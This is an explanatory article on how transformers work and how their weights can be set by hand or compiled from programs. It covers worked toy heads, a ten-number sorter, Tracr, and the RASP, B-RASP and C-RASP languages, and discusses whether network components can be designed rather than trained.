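# Compiling programs into transformer weights by hand, and what it shows about whether networks can be designed

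## How a transformer works and where its weights come from

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a prediction from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models use some version of it. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. These normally come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. But the architecture doesn't require training. A person can work the weights out on paper, a compiler can calculate them from a program, and since 2026 language models have written them out directly. Weights set in any of these ways are called hand-set, as opposed to trained. They offer a fairly direct test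 of how far people can design a neural network rather than train one and examine it afterwards.

### From tokens to a prediction

Take a vocabulary of three words, "cat", "sat" and "the", and the text "the cat sat". The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The simplest scheme is one-hot encoding: a variable with k possible values gets k dimensions, of which exactly one holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. So "cat" becomes (1,0,0), "sat" becomes (0,1,0) and "the" becomes (0,0,1). The layers that follow have no built-in representation of word order, so the embedding must also carry the position. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves for this. A second one-hot block will do here. If each token gets ten numbers, three for the word, three for the position and four zeros as working space, then "cat" at position 2 starts out as

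```
 word     position   previous word   pair
(1 0 0     0 1 0        0 0 0         0)
```

This vector is the start of the position's residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever a layer writes into some of the stream's dimensions stays there unless a later layer removes it. Real streams are much wider than ten numbers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

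Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies every position's vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values settle what information travels. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d_k, the length of the keys. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head takes the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

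Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the dimensions of the residual stream. Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Without the mask, a network being trained to predict the next word could copy it. The original design had eight heads in each layer, each with 64 dimensions. The heads run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

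Suppose one head copies the previous word into each position. At position 2, it adds (0,0,1), which stands for "the", to the third block, and the vector becomes (1,0,0 | 0,1,0 | 0,0,1 | 0).

The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector on its own. It consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function in between:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

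The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy network, a single hidden neuron can detect the pair "the cat". It adds the entry for "current word is cat" to the entry for "previous word is the" and subtracts 1. If both hold, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1; if only one holds, it is 0. W₂ then writes this number into the tenth dimension. This neuron computes a logical AND, but an MLP can do much more. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for encoding algorithms in weights, shows that one MLP can compute any true-or-false function of m bits. Its general recipe uses 2^m hidden neurons, one for each possible input.

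After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary word. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the row for "sat" has a 5 in the tenth column and every other entry in the matrix is zero, the scores at position 2 are 0 for "cat", 5 for "sat" and 0 for "the". The network therefore gives "sat" a probability of 0.987 as the word after "the cat".

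Real transformers add two complications: normalisation and limited numerical precision. In current designs, a normalisation layer comes before each attention block and each MLP. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, usually with a further trained rescaling. This keeps training stable but makes weights harder to set by hand. For example, the starting vector for "cat" has two ones and eight zeros, and normalisation turns each 1 into 2 and each 0 into −0.5. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by storing every value together with its negative, so that the mean is zero and the layer can only rescale. Precision depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while BF16 uses 16 bits and keeps between two and three, so 257 is rounded to 256.

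### Soft and hard attention

A program that fetches the previous word fetches exactly that word. An attention head computes an average, and the difference matters for everything that people try to build out of heads. Softmax gives position j the weight

e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

where the s's are the scores. Every weight is positive, however low the score. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a blend and no sort of selection. Multiply the scores by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, and the first weight rises to 0.99995. Hard attention is the limit of this process, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. If two positions tie for first place, they get half each in the limit, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes, although some theoretical constructions add a rule that picks the leftmost or the rightmost.

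A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) shows how much scaling of the scores is sufficient for soft attention to approximate hard attention. With n positions and a gap Δ between the best score and the runner-up, multiplying the scores by at least (ln(n − 1) − ln ε)/Δ brings every weight within ε of its hard value. For a gap of 1 and an error of one in a thousand, that factor is about 13.8 for a thousand positions and 20.7 for a million. It grows slowly with length, but no single value works for all lengths. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) calls the general problem "rather intricate" and lists several ways to handle it. A construction can scale the scores, round, let the position embeddings grow without bound, or use a form of normalisation that can amplify arbitrarily small differences. If it does none of these, it must accept that the margin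 between a yes and a no shrinks as inputs get longer. Rounding works because, as Yang and colleagues point out, soft attention is exactly hard attention once the weights of the losing positions are so small that the computer stores them as zero.

### Superposition

One-hot encoding is easy to read but uses a whole dimension for every value. A network can also store more features (properties of the input, such as "this word is a verb") than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, two dimensions can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers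 the original values. If the first and second are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network can still tell which two are active, but each reads at half strength.

The arrangement is therefore worthwhile when features are rarely active at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls WᵀW the interference matrix, where the columns of W are the feature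 directions. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much each feature leaks into the reading of another. These entries are all zero for one-hot features, but 0.31 for neighbouring features in a regular pentagon.

The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors cautioned that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

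### Why trained weights come without a description

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. The toy network gave "sat" a probability of 0.987, which is a loss of 0.013, while an even guess among three words is a loss of 1.10. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if the only weight is w and the loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 1 the loss is 4 and its slope is −4. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, a refined version of this procedure, to train their base model for 100,000 steps, which took twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

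The loss depends only on the outputs, so the many internal arrangements that produce the same outputs all have the same loss. For example, one can rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing what the model does. Somebody chose the ninth dimension of the toy network to mean "the previous word is *the*", but the ninth dimension of a trained network need not mean anything in particular, and superposition may have mixed several features into it.

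People who want to know what the parts of a trained transformer do must work backwards from its weights, which is laborious even for very small models. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix that describes one head's effect on the output has some 2.5 billion entries. They also note that developers and users keep discovering new capabilities of large models years after training. Still, some parts turn out to be simple. In a two-layer model, they found a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token. Heads in the second layer use its output to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

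### Setting one head by hand

The previous-token head is also a good first exercise in going the other way. The toy network needs one that fills the "previous word" block, and the following weights do the job:

```
               word    position  previous  pair

W_Q = β√3 × [ 0 0 0    0 1 0     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 0 1     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0     0 ]

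W_K   =     [ 0 0 0    1 0 0     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 1 0     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 0 1     0 0 0     0 ]

W_V   =     [ 1 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 1 0    0 0 0     0 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 1    0 0 0     0 0 0     0 ]

W_Oᵀ  =     [ 0 0 0    0 0 0     1 0 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 0 0     0 1 0     0 ]
            [ 0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 1     0 ]
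```

W_K copies a position's number. W_Q copies it shifted down by one, so that the query of position 3 matches the key of position 2. W_V copies the word, and W_O puts it into the third block. The factor √3 cancels the division by √d_k, and β sets how sharp the attention is.

At position 3, "sat", the scores for the three positions are 0, β and 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the head writes a mixture of all three words. With β = 10, position 2 gets a weight of 0.9999, and the head writes "cat" with an error of about one part in ten thousand. The first position has no predecessor, and the mask lets it attend only to itself, so the head records "the" as the word before "the". A designer has to handle this case, for instance by starting every text with a special marker.

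No data went into these matrices, and each of the 120 entries was chosen for a reason. But the head works for only three positions, because one-hot vectors need a separate dimension for each position. Yang and colleagues describe versions that need fewer dimensions. One replaces the one-hot vectors with almost-perpendicular ones, as in superposition, so the width grows only with the logarithm of the length. Another stores position j as the two numbers j and j² and sets the score to 2(i − 1)j − j², which is highest at j = i − 1. For i = 3, the scores for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4 and 3. This version takes a handful of dimensions at any length, but the stored numbers grow with the position, and by position 17 BF16 can no longer store the square exactly.

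Translating rules into networks is older than the transformer. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) presented KBANN, a system that turned a set of logical rules into a network and then refined it by training on examples. According to *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, the network's structure matched the dependencies among the rules. A rule such as "A holds if B and C hold" becomes a unit for A with strong connections from B and C and a threshold that only the two together can pass, much like the "the cat" neuron above. The rules only had to be approximately correct, since training could repair them. In 1996 Omlin and Giles showed how to build finite automata into recurrent networks. Finite automata are machines that step between a fixed number of states as they read symbols, and recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time. The corresponding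 tools for transformers are RASP, a programming language shaped like the architecture, and Tracr and ALTA, which compile programs into weights.

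## What it would mean for a network component to be designable

Setting the weights of one previous-token head by hand is far from enough to establish the broader claim that anyone who understands how networks compute can specify useful components directly instead of training them. Writers on this question also disagree less than their slogans suggest.

### Grown or designed

An early version of the claim comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). On this account, machine learning advances by trying techniques on benchmarks and keeping whichever ones work. With much better tools for looking inside networks, researchers might "design our systems deliberately by understanding why our models work". Olah compared this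 to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Hubinger stressed that this was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was pretty accurate, and added that principled design would need a lot of progress before it could seriously compete with the methods then in use.

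But Olah also says that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does, but can't predict the exact structure that emerges. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing AI systems as "grown, not crafted" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they write that when developers demand a new ability, the resulting solution is "not something an engineer chose with purpose".

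*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as its standard for a crafted system. They say Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it. They estimate that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

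These statements describe how companies make large models today, and none of them rules out design in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" in the book's online resources when asked whether intelligence is understandable in principle. A transformer can even meet the Deep Blue standard, since every number in the hand-set previous-token head has a known purpose. It is still an open question whether people can make anything useful that way.

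"Design" also has a weaker sense, in which people guide training but training still sets the weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, looks forward to "the deliberate engineering of the internal representations and mechanisms" of AI systems. But the "intentional design" it described in February 2026 uses interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each datapoint, and one of its principles is not to fight gradient descent. Hand-set networks bear on the stronger claim that people can specify at least some parts of a network themselves.

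### A component that sorts ten numbers

Sorting makes a good test case because there is little dispute about the right answer. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by ten different whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the network has no causal mask, so that every position can see the whole list. Two attention heads with an MLP between them can sort it:

1. At each number, the first head attends equally to the marker and to every smaller number. If there are k smaller numbers, the marker's share is 1/(k + 1), and the head writes this fraction into the residual stream.
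2. The MLP turns the fraction back into k, which is the number's place in the sorted list, counting from 0.
3. At each place p, the second head attends to the number whose k equals p and copies it.

For the list 42, 7, 19, the fractions are 1/3, 1 and 1/2, the places are 2, 0 and 1, and the output is 7, 19, 42. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced the compiler of the same name, includes a program called sort_unique that works similarly.

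### Five conditions

A component is designable, in the sense that the claim needs, if it meets five conditions:

- Representation: some weights implement the algorithm.
- Specification: someone can say what the component should compute.
- Economy: the result is competitive in size and speed.
- Robustness: it survives noise, rounding, longer inputs and further training.
- Composition: it works together with other parts, trained ones included.

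The claim fails if any one of these conditions fails. If the network can't represent the computation, no weights will implement it, and without a specification nobody knows which weights to write. If the component is uneconomical, a trained network or ordinary code is a better choice. A fragile component stops working outside the conditions its proof assumes, and one that can't be combined with others is just a stand-alone program written as weights.

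One working construction shows only that a network can represent the function. Let g be the function we want, X the set of allowed inputs, and f_θ the function that a network with weights θ computes. The sorter shows that, for some θ, f_θ(x) = g(x) for every x in X. This is an existence claim, so one example proves it. But the builder started with a g that somebody could already write down, so the example doesn't show whether people can write down the functions they most want. It also doesn't show whether weights that need fewer resources exist, what happens if θ changes slightly or x falls outside X, or how the component behaves inside a larger network.

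Good evidence for representation is a proof that covers every allowed input, or an exhaustive test if there are few inputs. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to list ten different numbers below 100, so testing the sorter exhaustively is impractical. But the proof is short, since the count of smaller numbers in the list gives each number's place in the order. High accuracy on a sample is weaker evidence, because the sample may miss inputs on which the network fails. A failed training run is hardly evidence against representation, because suitable weights may exist that training didn't find.

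Sorting is easy to specify unless the list contains a repeated number. In 3, 1, 3, both threes have one smaller number, so both are assigned to the middle place and the last is left empty. *Tracr* breaks the tie by adding a small multiple of each token's position to its value. Evidence that a component has been specified would be a rule that settles such cases in advance and that its users accept as what they wanted. A set of examples is not enough, because it fixes the answer only for the inputs it contains, and a label such as "rank these by importance" doesn't settle them either. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) lists everyday programming tasks that are hard to reduce to clean rules, including raising alerts on important log lines and ranking search results by intent. The sorter could put the ten most important log lines in order only after something else had scored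 the lines.

To judge whether a component is economical, we have to compare it with both a trained network and ordinary code at equal accuracy. A bound on the size a construction needs can't replace that comparison. For example, the all-purpose MLP recipe by Yang and colleagues needs more than a million neurons for a function of 20 bits. The sorter takes 222 dimensions to sort ten numbers, because it uses one-hot encoding for the numbers, the positions, the computed places and the output. Some of those dimensions are clearly wasted. An experiment in *Tracr* used gradient descent to compress the compiled sort_unique model into a smaller residual stream. The compressed model stayed almost perfectly accurate, and apparently stored each token's target place as a single number instead of the compiler's one-hot block.

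In the same experiment, the compressed model still gave the right final answers, but the outputs of its individual layers no longer closely matched those of the compiled model. Further optimisation can therefore preserve what a component does while making the designer's account of how it works wrong, so a test of robustness to training should check both. Goodfire describes a related difficulty in trained models: if fitting the data requires some concept and a researcher blocks one direction of learning, the model eventually learns another way to express it.

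Rounding and length are easier to check. With ten numbers, the closest fractions are 1/9 and 1/10, so an error of 0.005 is harmless if the MLP's thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring values. A version of the design extended to longer lists and a larger range of numbers fails in BF16 once a list reaches 191 numbers, because BF16 rounds 1/190 and 1/191 to the same value. Neither a proof in exact arithmetic nor a test in FP32 would reveal this failure.

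Composition is probably the hardest condition to judge from a stand-alone model. The sorter reads one-hot numbers from known dimensions, whereas a trained language model may represent numbers in overlapping, unlabelled directions. Somebody would have to find those directions, translate them, and write the result where later layers can use it. At the first number in the list, the causal mask also blocks attention to the other nine, so the sorter would have to deliver its output at positions after the list. A trained model that sorts better with the component switched on and keeps its other abilities would be convincing evidence of composition. Two compiled parts that work together would be much weaker evidence, because Tracr prevents interference by reserving separate dimensions for every variable throughout the network.

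### Reading, architecture and tools

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish progress in interpretability from progress in design, and insist that seeing a problem in a network is different from being able to fix it. They also describe a case in which interpretability did lead to a fix. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at what was most active inside the model as it answered, and found associations with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. This was impressive debugging, but nobody built a part that compares decimals, and the demonstration doesn't show how to build one.

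Being able to set weights also doesn't imply being able to read a trained network. A compiler starts from an empty transformer, so compiling a sorting program doesn't show how a trained model sorts. And if a language model writes the weights, there may be no human who understands them. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, reported a claim by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had manually programmed the weights of a network that plays Go. If true, this would be evidence about what can be written into weights, but it would not show that people understand enough to write them.

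Choosing a good architecture is also different from designing a component. Amodei notes that developers decide on the basic architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, while the model's "actual cognitive mechanisms emerge organically" from these. Vaswani and colleagues designed the attention head, but they did not decide that some heads would attend to the previous token. In 2019, the best success for principled design that Olah could name was a fix for checkerboard patterns in generated images. That fix also changed the architecture, and training still found the weights.

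Finally, a language model can sort ten numbers correctly by writing and running a line of Python. The sorting happens outside the network, so this isn't evidence that anyone can design a sorting component within it. But tool use does make such a component harder to justify, because a hand-set sorter has to offer something that a call to ordinary code can't, such as a result partway through the network's computation that later layers can use immediately.

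### Why researchers built Tracr

Tracr, the best-known compiler for transformers, was made for interpretability research, although it is natural to cite it as proof that people can design transformers. The paper, subtitled *Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability*, addresses the difficulty of checking interpretability results. A researcher who claims to have found the algorithm inside a trained network usually has no independent record of the true one. In a compiled model, the true algorithm is known because it is the program that went into the compiler.

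Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on a layer's vectors to find out whether the layer holds some piece of information. Probe results are hard to interpret, but in a compiled sorter the researcher already knows where the target place first appears and can check whether the probe finds it there. *Tracr* also proposes using compiled models to study phenomena such as superposition in isolation, and to build intuition about how transformers might carry out algorithms.

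The paper acknowledges that "we will likely never compile fully featured language models in Tracr", and it treats success on compiled models as a minimum bar for an interpretability method. Compiled models are simpler than trained ones, and their variables line up with individual dimensions. A method could exploit that alignment and still work poorly on real networks.

A testbed needs a known program, but it can be bulky and fragile. Tracr was built to make testbeds, so conclusions about design need further evidence on economy, robustness and composition, which its makers had little reason to collect. For the same reason, the large size of its models doesn't show that network components can't be designed. *Tracr* suggests several improvements, such as using a proper solver to arrange the layers and training layers separately before assembling them, though the second would reintroduce training.

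One proposed use of compiled components comes close to design. Researchers would replace part of a trained model with a compiled part to test whether they have understood the original. *Tracr* cites earlier work by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 + 5 on a clock face makes 2. They replaced some of its components with idealised versions and found that this could improve performance. This is a small piece of evidence for composition. But the specification came from the trained network, since the researchers had to work out its algorithm before they could write a cleaner version.

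## RASP, a programming language shaped like a transformer

Describing heads and MLPs in words works for one sorter but is clumsy for anything longer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language for this, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Finite automata already served as a simple abstract model of recurrent networks, and RASP was meant to do the same for transformers. It contains only operations that correspond to parts of a transformer, so a finished program shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it.

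### Sequences and selectors

Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per input position. The language supplies two sequences to start from. On "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The programmer builds everything else from these:

- An elementwise operation calculates a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It stands for the MLP.
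- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as ==. It fills a table, called a selector, with a 1 wherever the key of the column and the query of the row satisfy the comparison. It stands for a head's attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence and, for each row, averages the sequence's values in the selected columns. It stands for the head's weighted average. If a row selects nothing, the result is a default value, normally 0.
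- `selector_width` counts the selected columns in each row. It is shorthand for one or two select-aggregate pairs and some elementwise arithmetic.

Each `aggregate` runs in an attention head, which must be in a later layer than any head whose output it uses. Two aggregates in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether a selector picks a pair of positions can depend only on the values at those two positions, just as an attention score depends on one query and one key.

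### Reversing "hello"

To reverse a word, each position must fetch the letter at the opposite end. The program has three lines:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line is needed because a position doesn't know how long the input is. `select(1, 1, ==)` compares 1 with 1 everywhere, so every row selects all five columns. The indicator sequence is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and its average is 1/5. The MLP inverts this to get 5, then calculates `length - indices - 1`, which is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. These are the queries for the second selector, in which the numbers in brackets show what each position is looking for:

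```
         h e l l o
h (4)    0 0 0 0 1
e (3)    0 0 0 1 0
l (2)    0 0 1 0 0
l (1)    0 1 0 0 0
o (0)    1 0 0 0 0
```

Each row selects one letter, and reading down the rows gives o, l, l, e, h. The second head's queries depend on the first head's output, so reversal takes two layers with one head each.

### Counting the letters of "hello"

The histogram program returns, for each letter, how often it occurs in the word. In RASP it is `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))`, and the selector looks like this:

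```
     h e l l o
h    1 0 0 0 0
e    0 1 0 0 0
l    0 0 1 1 0
l    0 0 1 1 0
o    0 0 0 0 1
```

The row totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which is the answer. But a head averages and can't add up, so `selector_width` has to get the totals indirectly. It first makes every row select position 0 as well:

```
     h e l l o
h    1 0 0 0 0
e    1 1 0 0 0
l    1 0 1 1 0
l    1 0 1 1 0
o    1 0 0 0 1
```

A head with this pattern averages the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A row with w selected columns gets 1/w, because exactly one of those columns holds a 1. Inverting gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, and subtracting 1 for the added column gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. Only the first position is wrong, because its row already selected position 0. A second head finds which rows selected position 0 in the original selector and returns 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Adding this gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Neither head uses the other's output, so the histogram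 takes one layer with two heads.

If the input starts with a marker that is never counted as a letter, the second head is unnecessary. Every letter selects the marker and its own copies, so subtracting 1 always gives the right count. The ten-number sorter in the previous section used its start marker in the same way. Other researchers had noticed that many heads in the language model BERT attend to separator tokens, and had guessed that these heads were doing nothing. Weiss and her co-authors suggested that separators may also help heads to count.

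### Programs and trained transformers

RASP can also express larger programs. Bhattamishra and colleagues had earlier designed a transformer by hand that checks two types of brackets independently of each other. The RASP version is 23 lines long and compiles to two layers and three heads, the same as the hand design.

To test whether these counts apply to real networks, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on sequences of up to 100 tokens. They used 50,000 training examples per task and four runs per size. In the double histogram task, the network outputs, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In the "most frequent" task, it lists the distinct tokens from most to least common. In the bracket tasks, it labels every prefix of the input as balanced, still completable or impossible to complete. The last four columns give the average test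 accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2, 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram, no marker | 1, 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
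| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

The predicted sizes were nearly always sufficient. They were clearly necessary for reversal and the double histogram, barely necessary for the brackets, and unnecessary for sorting. With only 100 possible tokens, the one-layer sorting networks seem to have sorted by counting how often each token occurs. A program shows that some number of layers is enough, but a better program may need fewer. The predicted size for two types of brackets also relies on an operation that RASP lacks. Without it, the program takes four layers with up to two heads each.

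A trained network can match a program's accuracy without running the same program. The attention patterns matched fully only for the histogram with a start marker. In the reversal network, the second layer's head behaved exactly like `flip`, but the first layer's head attended more to the last position instead of attending to all positions equally. That may be a shortcut, since the last position's index reveals the length.

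In a further experiment, Weiss and her co-authors trained networks on the double histogram, sorting and "most frequent" tasks, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the attention weights differed from the program's selectors. All three networks reached at least 99% accuracy with attention patterns similar to the programs'. This is good evidence that softmax attention can approximate these selectors at lengths up to 100. But the weights still came from training, and nobody tested longer inputs.

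### What RASP idealises

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists three strong assumptions behind RASP: heads average over exactly the selected positions, selectors can use any comparison, and MLPs can compute any computable function.

Softmax can only approximate exact selection, and it needs larger scores to do so on longer inputs. Its weights also always sum to 1, so a head can't select nothing. In the histogram's second head, four of the five rows select nothing and should return 0, but a real head that gives all positions the same score in those rows returns 1/5.

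Small errors matter most when one component feeds another. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* explains the difficulty with Michael Hahn's result about softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded position embeddings and position-wise functions that can't amplify small differences without limit. In such a network, changing one of n input symbols changes any output by at most order 1/n. In RASP, one head can test whether the number of a's is odd by counting them and taking the remainder after division by 2, which gives exactly 0 or 1. Softmax transformers can also do this task, but the gap between their "odd" and "even" outputs shrinks towards zero as the input grows, so a component that needs an exact 0 or 1 can't use those outputs.

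Arbitrary comparisons also take up dimensions, which RASP does not count. If keys and queries are one-hot, the weight matrices can store a complete table of which key matches which query. RASP also allows the step from 1/w to w as an elementwise operation without counting the computation it needs, although a ReLU network computes piecewise linear functions and can match 1/x exactly at only finitely many points.

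Unrestricted elementwise functions would make the layer count meaningless if precision were also unbounded. For the bit string 1011, each position can multiply its bit by 2 to the power of its index, which gives 1, 0, 4 and 8. One head averages these to 3.25 and also supplies the length, 4. Their product is 13, which together with the length identifies the whole string. A single elementwise function could then return any answer, so one layer with one head could compute every computable function of a bit string. No real network can do this, because a string of 100 bits needs 100 binary digits and FP32 keeps 24. The layer counts are informative only because people write RASP programs with simple elementwise functions.

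### B-RASP keeps selection and drops numbers

Researchers have since removed these idealisations in different ways to get exact results. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines B-RASP, in which every value is true or false. An attention operation selects the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition. For example, the previous-token head selects the rightmost of all earlier positions, and needs no position embeddings.

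B-RASP has been proved exactly as powerful as transformers with hard attention, masking and no position embeddings, because any program or transformer of one kind can be translated into the other. Both recognise the star-free languages, which are the sets of strings that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. The set of strings that repeat ab, such as ababab, is star-free, but the set of strings made up of an even number of a's and nothing else is not.

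The restriction rules out both programs for "hello", the histogram and the reversal. The histogram needs numbers. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) extended B-RASP to programs that output a sequence and showed that it computes exactly the first-order rational functions. This class, which is tied to finite-state machines, does not include reversal.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin also warned that their results don't apply to softmax attention. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* partly closed this gap by showing that a softmax transformer can simulate any B-RASP program that recognises a language, if either the factor that scales its attention scores or its position embeddings grow in proportion to the input's length.

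### C-RASP keeps counting and drops selection

Yang and Chiang took the opposite approach with C-RASP. Its values are truth values and whole numbers, and it gathers information only by counting the positions so far where a condition holds. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, but it can't divide them, multiply them together or look up a particular position. C-RASP assumes the causal mask, so the letter count for "hello" becomes the running count 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

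These restrictions remove the need for exact selection. To count, a head attends equally to every visible position, which softmax does exactly when all scores are equal. The head still averages, so after i symbols and a start marker it stores a count C as C/(i + 1). RASP would have to invert this fraction. C-RASP only compares fractions with the same denominator, and C₁/(i + 1) is smaller than C₂/(i + 1) exactly when C₁ is smaller than C₂. The differences get tiny on long inputs, but layer normalisation can stretch them back to full size, which is one way around Hahn's result. Assuming exact arithmetic, Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a standard softmax transformer that works at any input length.

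Some simple tasks take more layers without selection. A RASP program can recognise the word "hello" with one layer and one head by checking at each position whether the letter is the right one for that index, then averaging the results. Yang and Chiang's C-RASP program has no indices, so it must establish the order of the letters by nested counting. It counts the h's, then the e's with an h before them, then the l's with such an e before them. These three counts take three layers. At the final "o", the program requires two such l's and a total length of five.

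C-RASP can check one type of bracket nested to any depth, which B-RASP can't. But Yang and Chiang suspected that C-RASP can't detect two a's in a row, which is easy in B-RASP, and doubted that it can check two types of properly nested brackets. RASP can check any number of bracket types without extra layers or heads, but this ability may depend on its idealisations.

### How closely C-RASP matches real transformers

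Conversely, Yang and Chiang showed that C-RASP covers everything a transformer without position embeddings can do if it rounds its numbers, as real transformers do. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves an exact equivalence for transformers that round everywhere except inside the attention average. A language has a C-RASP program with k nested counts if and only if such a transformer with k layers recognises it.

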